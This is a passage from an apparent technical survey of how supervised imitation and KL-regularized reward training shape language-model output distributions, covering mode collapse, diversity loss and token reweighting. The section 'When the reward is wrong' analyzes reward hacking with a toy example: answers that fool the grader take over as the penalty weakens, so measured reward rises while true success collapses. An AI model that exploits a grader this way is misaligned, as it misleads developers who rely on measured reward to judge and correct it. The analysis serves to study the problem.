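The denominators are positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a probability distribution:

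$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and lowers the objective otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls $\pi^*$ the tilted distribution. If the student can't represent $\pi^*$, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL to $\pi^*$.

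*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The derivation shows that at the optimum, $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ has the same value for every output. If one output had a higher value than another, moving a little probability from the lower one to the higher one would improve the objective.

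In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^2$, or about 7.39, before normalization. The table compares the optimum for two reference models: the starting model and a student that already imitates the teacher perfectly.

| Answer | Teacher | Starting model | Optimum from starting model | Optimum from perfect imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
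| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

When reward training begins from the starting model, the probability of D rises from 0.05 to 0.09, although the teacher never gives this answer. When it begins from the perfect imitator, the probability of D stays at zero however large its reward, because the formula multiplies each answer's reference probability, which is zero for D. A real language model would give D some tiny probability, and the practical question would be whether training ever samples it.

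The penalty also determines which of the perfect policies training favors. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum from the starting model approaches probabilities of 0.60 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.10 for D. This is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Dymetman calls it the filtered model and proves that it has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of all policies that are always right.

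The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the starting model. For right-or-wrong rewards, the tilt multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. To reach 90% correct, a model that starts at 50% needs a $\beta$ of about 0.45, while one that starts at 10% needs 0.23. The effect also varies by prompt. With $\beta$ at 0.45, accuracy rises to 90% on a prompt that the model gets right half the time, but only to about 50% on one that it gets right 10% of the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the share of right answers they want and calculate $\beta$ from it.

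Reward-based training can have the teacher's distribution as its optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a reward of $\beta \log(p(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ makes the tilted distribution equal to $p$, for any target $p$ within the reference model's support. If $p$ is the teacher, the objective reduces to minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL from student to teacher, so maximizing it minimizes the same KL that on-policy distillation usually minimizes. When the optimum of reward-based training differs from the teacher, the difference therefore comes from the information in the reward.

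### The tilt as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each output, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of a right answer are 1 to 1. The reward favors right answers by 7.39 to 1, so the posterior odds are also 7.39 to 1. A large $\beta$ weakens the evidence, and an output with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability regardless of its reward.

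This reading separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. RL with a KL penalty corresponds to variational inference, which fits a model to a posterior by minimizing reverse KL. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every output that fails a check gives exactly the filtered model without any training, though in the example it takes two draws on average to get each accepted answer. A developer could also train on the accepted answers by maximum likelihood, which minimizes the forward KL from the filtered model to the student. The filtered model can therefore be the target of likelihood training as well as the limit of reward-based training.

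Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes outputs degenerate, they write, while a non-RL method that minimizes forward KL to a target works about as well as RL with the penalty. They conclude that the penalty explains why RL with it succeeds. More recent practice weakens the claim about degenerate outputs, since the K2 Team used no KL penalty for its largest model's specialists. The word "evidence" is also imprecise here, because developers choose $\beta$ rather than estimate it from data. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help with such choices. It also doesn't explain the experimental finding they cite that expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model.

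### One peak or two

Forward KL is often called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) gives the standard example of a student with one peak imitating a teacher with two.

Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves, centered at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The student is a single bell curve. Forward KL is lowest when the student matches the target's mean and variance, with a center of 0 and a standard deviation of 3.16. Reverse KL is lowest when the student sits almost exactly on one of the peaks.

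| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Center 0, standard deviation 3.16 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Center 3, standard deviation 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The broad student puts 25% of its outputs between −1 and 1, where the target puts only 2.3%. The narrow student leaves out almost all outputs near −3. Its reverse KL is about log 2, because it gives outputs near its own peak about twice the probability that the target does.

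The contrast depends on the student being limited to one bell curve. A student that could have two peaks would reach the target under either measure, since both are zero only when the distributions match. In the four-answer example, minimizing reverse KL with a flexible student produces the full tilted distribution, not just its most probable answer.

Even for a restricted student, "covering" and "seeking" can be poor descriptions. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with a target of (0.05, 0.70, 0.25) over three actions and only two available policies, (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.05, 0.75). Forward KL is lower for the first policy (1.172 versus 1.503) because it gives somewhat more probability to the target's most common action. Reverse KL is lower for the second (0.969 versus 1.708) because the first usually takes an action that the target rarely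 takes. Both policies concentrate on one action and give little probability to the target's peak.

The target may itself be close to one-peaked. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the optimum, from which $Z$ drops out:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

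If a grader scores two essays 0.9 and 0.8, and the reference model gives them equal probability, then at $\beta = 0.01$ the first is about 22,000 times as probable as the second under the optimum. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues use as an example of weak regularization, the factor is $e^{100}$. When the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so the ratio of probabilities is the same as under the reference model. B is therefore six times as probable as D at the optimum for every $\beta$, as it was before training.

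Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does not make this optimum more even. Maximizing $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\beta = 0.5$, the example's optimum is 0.19, 0.49, 0.24 and 0.08. The ratio of B to D is still six, and the model is wrong more often than under the reverse penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the forward penalty leaves 4.8% of the probability on A, compared with 0.005% for the reverse penalty. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that both penalties leave some wrong answers in the optimum for every positive $\beta$.

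This fits a result in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), where the reverse penalty worked better than the forward one for training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. The paper's explanation is that the forward penalty kept the outputs more varied than was useful for the task.

### Why reward training loses diversity

Models trained on verifiable rewards often get better at pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, but worse at pass@$k$, the share solved at least once in $k$ attempts, when $k$ is large. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call this a central paradox of the method. The fall in pass@$k$ suggests that the model repeats a few approaches and no longer tries others that would sometimes have worked.

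d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the loss more directly. Their benchmark, ModeBench, consists of problems with several distinct solutions, such as coloring a graph, and its checker reports which solution an answer uses. Their measure of diversity is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RL algorithms on five kinds of problem, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 held-out Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, the number was as low as 22.

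The strongest commercial and open models also often repeat the same answers. Seven of them correctly answered 99.1% of the questions at the first three difficulty levels, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the harder graph problems in all 1,024 attempts, yet eight attempts at the same problem gave an average of only 1.16 different colorings. These tests don't show that RL is the cause, because d'Aliberti and colleagues had no earlier versions of these models to compare them with.

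In the four-answer example, the starting model gives the right answers B, C and D in the proportions 6:3:1, so two right answers sampled from it differ with probability $1 - (0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.54$. With equal rewards and a reverse KL penalty, the optimum keeps these proportions for every $\beta$, so the probability stays at 0.54. If training lowers this probability, the rewards were unequal, there was no penalty, or training did not reach the optimum.

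Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the objective of expected reward. They analyze gradient ascent in very small steps for a model that has one adjustable number (a logit) for each outcome. For two outcomes $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the current average reward. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gains on the other, and the more it gains, the faster it grows. We can calculate the effect for the four answers. If we follow this equation without a penalty until the model is right 99% of the time, B has a probability of 0.88, C 0.09 and D 0.02. The chance that two right answers differ falls from 0.54 to 0.21, although all three have earned the same reward throughout.

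Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears among the answers sampled for the prompt. In the example, this leads to equal shares for B, C and D. They added it to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers per prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark where each question has a known set of valid answers, and measured what share of those answers appeared in the trained model's samples.

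| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D reconstruction | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are large improvements, but the theorem supports less than Sinha and colleagues claim. They describe collapse as inevitable with or without a KL penalty, but their equation has no penalty term. With a penalty, the best policy for a flexible model is the tilted distribution, which preserves the proportions among equally good answers. Their claim that a penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse, and that developers have to tune it carefully, is better supported.

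GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model that loses diversity is often matching its target correctly, because the target itself turns small differences in reward into enormous differences in probability when $\beta$ is low. They raise the reward of a good answer that is rare under the reference model until its target probability equals that of a common good answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, C would need a bonus of $0.5 \log(0.30/0.15)$, or 0.35, and D a bonus of 0.90. The optimum then gives 0.31 each to B, C and D and 0.07 to A. They report that the method increased diversity without reducing quality, both for language models and for models that design molecules.

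This account works well for graded rewards. When rewards are equal, it explains why a rare solution stays rare compared with a common one, but not why it becomes rarer, as happened in ModeBench. d'Aliberti and colleagues similarly conclude that right-or-wrong rewards do not themselves favor concentration, and that the loss of diversity comes from the dynamics of training on the model's own samples.

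Dymetman also considers a student that can't represent the target. In a toy model, outputs are sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The student chooses each token from the previous one alone, so it can't use the first token when choosing the third. To produce only valid sequences, it must concentrate on a few of them. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy found by gradient ascent puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 0.1$, it puts 97% on 000 alone.

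The total variation distance from this kind of collapsed policy to the filtered model is about 0.67, while another student in the same class achieves about 0.37. But greater diversity comes with lower validity here. The student with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model produces valid sequences only 39% of the time, barely more than the 35% before training. A developer who needs just one valid sequence would choose the collapsed student.

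The collapse can also happen without misspecification. Dymetman tried a student that could represent the filtered model exactly, and at low $\beta$ gradient ascent still ended near a single sequence. Starting from a solution found at a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem. The path of training caused the collapse in this case, since the objective's true optimum was diverse and the student could represent it.

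Other papers attribute the problem to reverse KL itself. *The Choice of Divergence* proposes replacing it with measures that penalize a model for abandoning what the reference model did. The paper describes the forward-KL version as a form of experience replay, meaning continued training on stored earlier outputs. According to Dymetman, the new measures improved both pass@1 and pass@$k$.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same diagnosis and adds a second loss to GRPO. This loss compares the model's relative probabilities within each group of sampled answers with a target proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a temperature. On optimization problems such as finding short routes, solution quality relative to a strong reference solver rose from 40.1% to 43.9% with text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. Mathematical reasoning improved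 by 2.0%.

However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. The added loss is a squared error, which they chose over forward KL because its gradients are bounded. This loss also changes the target by giving sampled answers with equal rewards equal target probabilities, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. The gains could come from this more even target, as in the method of GX-Chen and colleagues.

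There is also disagreement about how much protection any fixed penalty gives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the tilted distribution gives every output a nonzero probability whenever the reference model does. That is true, but a probability of $e^{-100}$ is also nonzero. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties both allow nearly all the probability to go to one strategy when the gap in reward between the best and second-best strategies is large enough compared with $\beta$. (Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric relative of KL.)

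Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy eventually dropped sharply under all five training recipes they tried, including two with these penalties. Their remedy is to prompt the model with different solution methods during training and balance how quickly each improves. It beat the baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the loss of strategies, but the strong models in ModeBench are nearly always right while using very few solutions per problem, so relying on a few solutions to each problem doesn't seem to be enough to ruin accuracy.

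d'Aliberti and colleagues compared a KL penalty with replay. Their method stores one example of each correct solution that the model discovers and trains on all the stored examples equally. For each prompt, the added loss is the log loss per token of a stored example, averaged over all the solutions found so far. This is maximum likelihood training, up to the division by length, with the model's own past successes as the teacher. Training therefore no longer depends on sampling a rare solution again. Combined with an RL algorithm, it raised the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B's pass@8 by 90% compared with a standard algorithm and gave 1.9 times the effective number of solutions.

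A KL penalty strong enough to preserve the same diversity lowered accuracy on average over the three problem types where the comparison was possible. The penalty did better on two of the five types, Python and meal planning, because the starting model was already varied enough. Replay can preserve only what sampling has found, and a penalty is limited to the diversity already in the reference model.

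### When the reward is wrong

Suppose the grader in the four-answer example mistakenly gives A a reward of 1.5, while B, C and D still get 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum from the starting model puts a probability of 0.73 on A. The expected measured reward rises from 1.25 to 1.37, so training appears to work, but the true share of right answers falls from 0.50 to 0.27. Lowering $\beta$ makes this worse, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the model is right less than 1% of the time.

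Maximum likelihood training never uses the grader, so a perfect imitator of the teacher is still right 40% of the time. The grader's mistake could enter through the data if a developer used the grader to filter the teacher's answers. But a filter that keeps answers scoring at least 1 would keep them all, and the student would still be right 40% of the time. The filter doesn't account for how far A's score exceeds the threshold, while the tilt turns that excess into a higher probability.

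Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward in a way the developer did not intend. It often starts as a rare behavior, so light training can help even when strong training does harm. Suppose a model gives ordinary wrong answers (reward 0) 50% of the time, right answers (reward 1) 49% of the time, and an answer that fools the grader (reward 1.5) 1% of the time.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Measured reward | True success |
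|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.25 |

The measured reward rises with each row of the table, while true success peaks and then collapses, so a developer who can see only the measured reward cannot tell when to stop.

A KL penalty limits how far training moves a model from the reference model, but it penalizes good and bad departures alike. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments in which an explicit penalty raised the measured reward at a given KL from the starting model but not the true reward. It adds that, in practice, a penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the KL reaches a chosen limit.

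Graders based on human preferences are trained on data that contains errors. Korbak and colleagues collect agreement rates from early RLHF studies. In one study, annotators agreed with each other on 68% of comparisons and with the researchers on 77%. Annotators agreed with each other on 72% in a second study and with the researchers on 63% in a third. A reward model trained on such labels has no single correct standard to learn. Korbak and colleagues note that language models can also exploit inputs on which a reward model fails.

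Imitation, in turn, copies the teacher's errors. Korbak and colleagues list offensive language, social bias and dishonesty among the features that language models pick up from their training text. In the example, the perfect imitator scores 0.40, while training the starting model on a correct reward with $\beta = 0.5$ would bring its score to 0.88.

A student that imitates its teacher perfectly does no worse than the teacher. Optimizing a faulty reward, however, can leave the model worse than both the teacher and the model it started from. Faults in the teacher and the reward can also compound. If a developer first trains the student to imitate this teacher perfectly and then optimizes the faulty reward with $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of A reaches 0.80 and the model is right only 20% of the time.

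## How each training update moves probability

The optimum of an objective is where training would end with a flexible student and unlimited computation. Real runs stop earlier, so what a student learns also depends on the individual updates.

### Two gradients on one prompt

The maximum likelihood gradient averages over the teacher's outputs:

$$\nabla J_{\text{MLE}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{teacher}}}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

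For the reward objective, we differentiate the expected reward and use the fact that $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$:

$$\nabla J_{\text{reward}} = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm based on it, samples outputs from the student and averages the expression in brackets. Developers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from $r(y)$. This reduces noise without changing the expected gradient, because the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the student's own outputs is zero.

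| | Maximum likelihood | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the output | Teacher | Current student |
| Weight on the output | 1 | Reward minus baseline |
| Can the weight be negative? | No | Yes |

In the four-answer example, suppose the student has one adjustable logit for each answer, and raising a logit makes its answer more likely. An update that makes answer $y$ more likely raises its logit in proportion to $1-\pi(y)$ and lowers every other logit $j$ in proportion to $\pi(j)$. Under maximum likelihood training, the average change in an answer's logit over the teacher's outputs is proportional to the teacher's probability for that answer minus the student's. Under the policy gradient, the average change is proportional to the student's probability for the answer times the answer's reward minus the average reward, or $\pi(y)\,(r(y)-0.50)$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer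 $y$.

| Answer | Teacher | Starting model | Reward | SFT push | Policy gradient push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1 | −0.05 | +0.075 |
| D | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.05 | +0.025 |

SFT raises A because the teacher gives A more often than the student does, while the policy gradient lowers A because A is wrong. Multiplying the two gradients answer by answer and adding the products gives −0.03. A small SFT step of size $\eta$ therefore lowers the expected reward by about $0.03\eta$, and a policy gradient step of the same size raises the log loss by the same amount.

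The policy gradient pushes B six times as hard as D, although both are correct, because the student samples B six times as often. SFT doesn't weight its push by how often the student samples an answer. If the teacher always answered D, the push on D would be +0.95.

### When negative weights are safe

A negative weight lets training directly lower an output's probability. SFT can lower it only by raising the probability of other outputs. But negative weights are risky when the outputs come from a fixed dataset, as Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*.

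Suppose A makes up half of a file and has a reward of −1. These entries push A's logit by $-0.5\,(1-\pi(A))$, which approaches −0.5 as the student's probability for A approaches zero. The objective contains the term $-0.5 \log \pi(A)$, which has no upper limit, so training can keep improving the objective by driving A's logit toward minus infinity. In a neural network, this eventually damages other outputs. With on-policy sampling, the push is $-\pi(A)(1-\pi(A))$, which shrinks to zero because the student stops producing A.

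The standard correction for old data is importance sampling, which multiplies each output's weight by the ratio of its probability under the student to its probability under $\mu$, the model that generated the data. This restores the on-policy gradient on average, but the ratio can vary enormously for long outputs. If the student gives each token a probability 5% higher than $\mu$ does, the ratio for a 200-token output is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

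Le Roux and colleagues use different update rules for positive and negative rewards. Outputs with a positive reward get the ordinary SFT update, so the student learns unlikely good outputs quickly. Outputs with a negative reward get an update weighted by $\min(\pi/\mu, 1)$. If the student's probability for A falls from 0.5 to 0.005, for example, the weight falls from 1 to 0.01.

They tested the rule by training Llama 3 8B on GSM8K solutions sampled from an earlier version of the model. As the student moved away from that earlier version, uncorrected REINFORCE made it worse, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RL algorithm that limits how far each batch of samples can move the student, stopped improving it. The mixed rule continued to raise accuracy without a KL penalty.

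### How much information an example carries

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per output, however long the output is. If the student succeeds with probability $p$, the average information is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives an average of 1 bit of information when the success rate is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1%, because the result is nearly always failure. With 16 attempts at a prompt with a 1% success rate, there is an 85% chance that all of them fail, and the student then learns nothing about which approach works.

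A demonstration $y$ gives the student a target for every token. Its information, measured as its surprisal under the student, is $-\log_2 \pi_\theta(y)$ bits. If the student assigns a probability of 0.9 to each token of a 1,000-token demonstration, that is 152 bits. Many of those bits may concern wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

Unlike the demonstration, the reward bit measures the quality of an answer the student actually gives. In the four-answer example, a demonstration of A carries exactly 1 bit, since the student gives A a probability of 0.50. A reward for one of the student's own answers also carries 1 bit on average. But A is wrong, and the demonstration raises its probability while the reward lowers it. The demonstration also provides no information about whether the student's B, C or D is right.

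The one-bit limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards. A graded score or feedback on intermediate steps can carry more.

### Imitation rewritten as reward training

The two gradients have similar forms, and Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, turn one into the other. For a demonstrated output $y^*$, let the reward be 1 if the student's output matches $y^*$ exactly and 0 otherwise. If we also weight each output by one over its probability, then

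$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \pi_\theta(y^*)\, \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y^*)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*) = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*)$$

The right side is the SFT gradient. If the demonstration is C, 15% of the student's samples would match it, and each match would have a weight of 1/0.15, or about 6.7. *GFT* (2026) gives a similar derivation.

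Wu and colleagues blame this weight for SFT's weaker generalization. They argue that the weight becomes excessive and makes training unstable when the student gives a demonstration a very low probability. Their argument is only partly convincing. SFT never draws the rare matching samples, so the enormous weight never multiplies an update. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is now the student's probability for that token, so it never exceeds 1. However, SFT does push hardest on the tokens to which the student gives the lowest probability.

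The proposed remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by $p$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient, so the push becomes $p(1-p)$.

| Student's probability for the teacher's token | SFT push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

DFT gives almost no weight to tokens to which the student assigns very low probability. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 worked solutions and measured their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

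| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

When trained on about 140,000 of its own correct answers, the smallest Qwen model reached 24.0% with SFT and 35.4% with DFT. GRPO with four samples per question reached 32.0%.

These are large gains for a one-line change, but the derivation doesn't fully explain them. It concerns complete outputs, but only the token-level version of the change works. Weighting the loss by the probability of the complete output left accuracy at 15.8%, no better than before training, because such probabilities are so small that the training signal almost disappears.

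That version maximizes the average probability of the teacher's next token rather than the average log-probability, because $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$. The student then does best by putting all its probability on the teacher's most common choice, as with the improper scoring rule discussed earlier. If each of the four answers is a single token, DFT's expected push from the starting model is the policy gradient with the teacher's probability as the reward. It raises A by 0.0975, almost as much as SFT does, and the student eventually always answers A.

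DFT therefore no longer guarantees that the student approaches the teacher's distribution. Concentrating probability on common tokens may be useful in mathematics, where the most common next token is often a good one. Wu and colleagues sampled all models at temperature 1, so some of DFT's advantage might disappear if the SFT models were sampled at a lower temperature.

### Where the reweighting fails

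DFT does poorly when the student needs to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The student assigns low probabilities to the tokens that state an unfamiliar fact, so DFT gives them little weight.

The rewriting also makes SFT look more on-policy than it is. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out that we can write the choice of the next token as an average over the student's policy, but the text before that token still comes from the teacher. DFT never shows the student a prefix containing one of its own mistakes, so it doesn't collect the examples that DAgger or RL would.

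Their second objection is that a nonnegative weight can shrink or enlarge the push toward the teacher's token but can't reverse it. If the teacher writes A, even a weight of zero only removes the push toward A. Li and colleagues propose running ordinary SFT first, freezing the learned change to the model's weights, and then training small gates that apply that change more strongly, more weakly or in reverse. Their gates beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points on mathematics, but they report results for the best of 42 gate ranges, chosen using the test benchmarks, which makes the comparison too favorable to the gates.

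Their tests also show how much DFT's value depends on the task. With LoRA training, DFT scored 15 to 17 points higher than ordinary SFT on mathematics for all three Qwen models. On code, it scored 2.6 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but 1.0 point lower for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5.7 points lower for Qwen3-4B-Base.

The weights can also create a feedback loop. If the student gives one demonstrated token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.02, DFT weights the first 40 times as heavily. Training can then raise the first token's probability further, which increases its weight again. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that DFT moved a model much farther from its starting point than SFT did when training on medical questions. The paper adds a forward KL penalty for moving the student's next-token probabilities away from the starting model's.

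| Task and model | Before | SFT | DFT | DFT with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Code, LLaMA-2-7B | 20.3 | 26.4 | 19.8 | 27.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 19.2 | 26.0 | 30.5 |

The first two rows used 10,000 training examples, and the last row used 100,000. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0% on medicine, so the penalty alone doesn't account for the gain. With 30,000 mathematics examples, DFT did slightly better without the penalty (27.7%) than with it (27.2%).

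The penalty more than doubled memory use and added 24% to training time, but training still took only 0.65 hours. In the same medical comparison, GRPO took 51.2 hours and scored 32.5%, and DAPO, a newer RL algorithm, took 21.6 hours and scored 42.3%.

### Filtered imitation as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the objectives themselves. They consider outputs sampled from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and kept only if they succeed. Importance sampling expresses the student's expected reward as an average over the reference policy's outputs:

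$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, r(y)\right]$$

For any positive $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Applying this to the ratio, with rewards that are never negative, gives

$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[r(y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y) \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

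If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only the successful outputs contribute to the last average. Up to a constant factor, it is their average log-probability, which SFT on the filtered file maximizes. Raising this likelihood therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

The filter supplies all the information about reward. Without it, every output would count as a success, the expected reward would be 1 for every student, and the inequality would reduce to the fact that the forward KL is nonnegative.

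The two sides of the bound are equal when the student gives every successful output the same probability as the reference policy does. If the student starts as a copy of the reference policy, its first step of filtered SFT is, in expectation, a policy gradient step. The bound then loosens as the student moves away from the reference policy. In the four-answer example, with the starting model as the reference, filtered SFT ends at 0.60 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.10 for D. The expected reward is then 1, but the bound is $0.5\,(1 + \log 2)$, or about 0.85. A student that always answers B also has an expected reward of 1, but its bound is minus infinity because it never gives the successful answers C and D. When the data come from a different model or a person, the bound can be loose from the start.

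Qin and Springenberg show how the loose bound can limit a student's performance. A player chooses between two levers, one that pays half the time and one that always pays. The reference policy pulls each equally often, so the successful examples contain twice as many pulls of the good lever as of the other. A student trained on these examples with SFT pulls the good lever two-thirds of the time and wins five-sixths of the time. SFT discards the failures, which would have shown that only the other lever ever fails.

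Each time the student generates a new file and training filters it again, the good lever's share rises, first to 4/5 and then to 8/9, and the winning rate rises to 0.90 and then 0.94. Each new file makes the current student the reference policy, so the bound is tight again at the start of the round.

Another way to tighten the bound is to weight each successful example by $q(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, where $q$ is a recent copy of the student. As $q$ approaches the current student, the gradient approaches the policy gradient, and in the lever example the student learns to always pull the good lever. The weights have the same variance problem as any importance ratio, so Qin and Springenberg limit their range. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct this way on 1,000 selected reasoning examples, and it scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 and 64.1% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 56.7%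 and 60.6% after ordinary SFT on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is three problems. They also had no access to the probabilities of Gemini, which wrote the examples, so they used the student's starting model as the reference, which the derivation doesn't cover.

Importance weighting helped less in later comparisons. In the medical tests of Zhu and colleagues, it scored 33.0%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that importance weighting trained much like the paper's own method but ended with lower performance.

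### Maximizing the likelihood of being right

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brings the logarithm into reward-based training. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the student answers prompt $x$ correctly. Ordinary RL with a right-or-wrong reward maximizes the average of $p(x)$ over prompts. The new method, MaxRL, aims at the average of $\log p(x)$, whose gradient is

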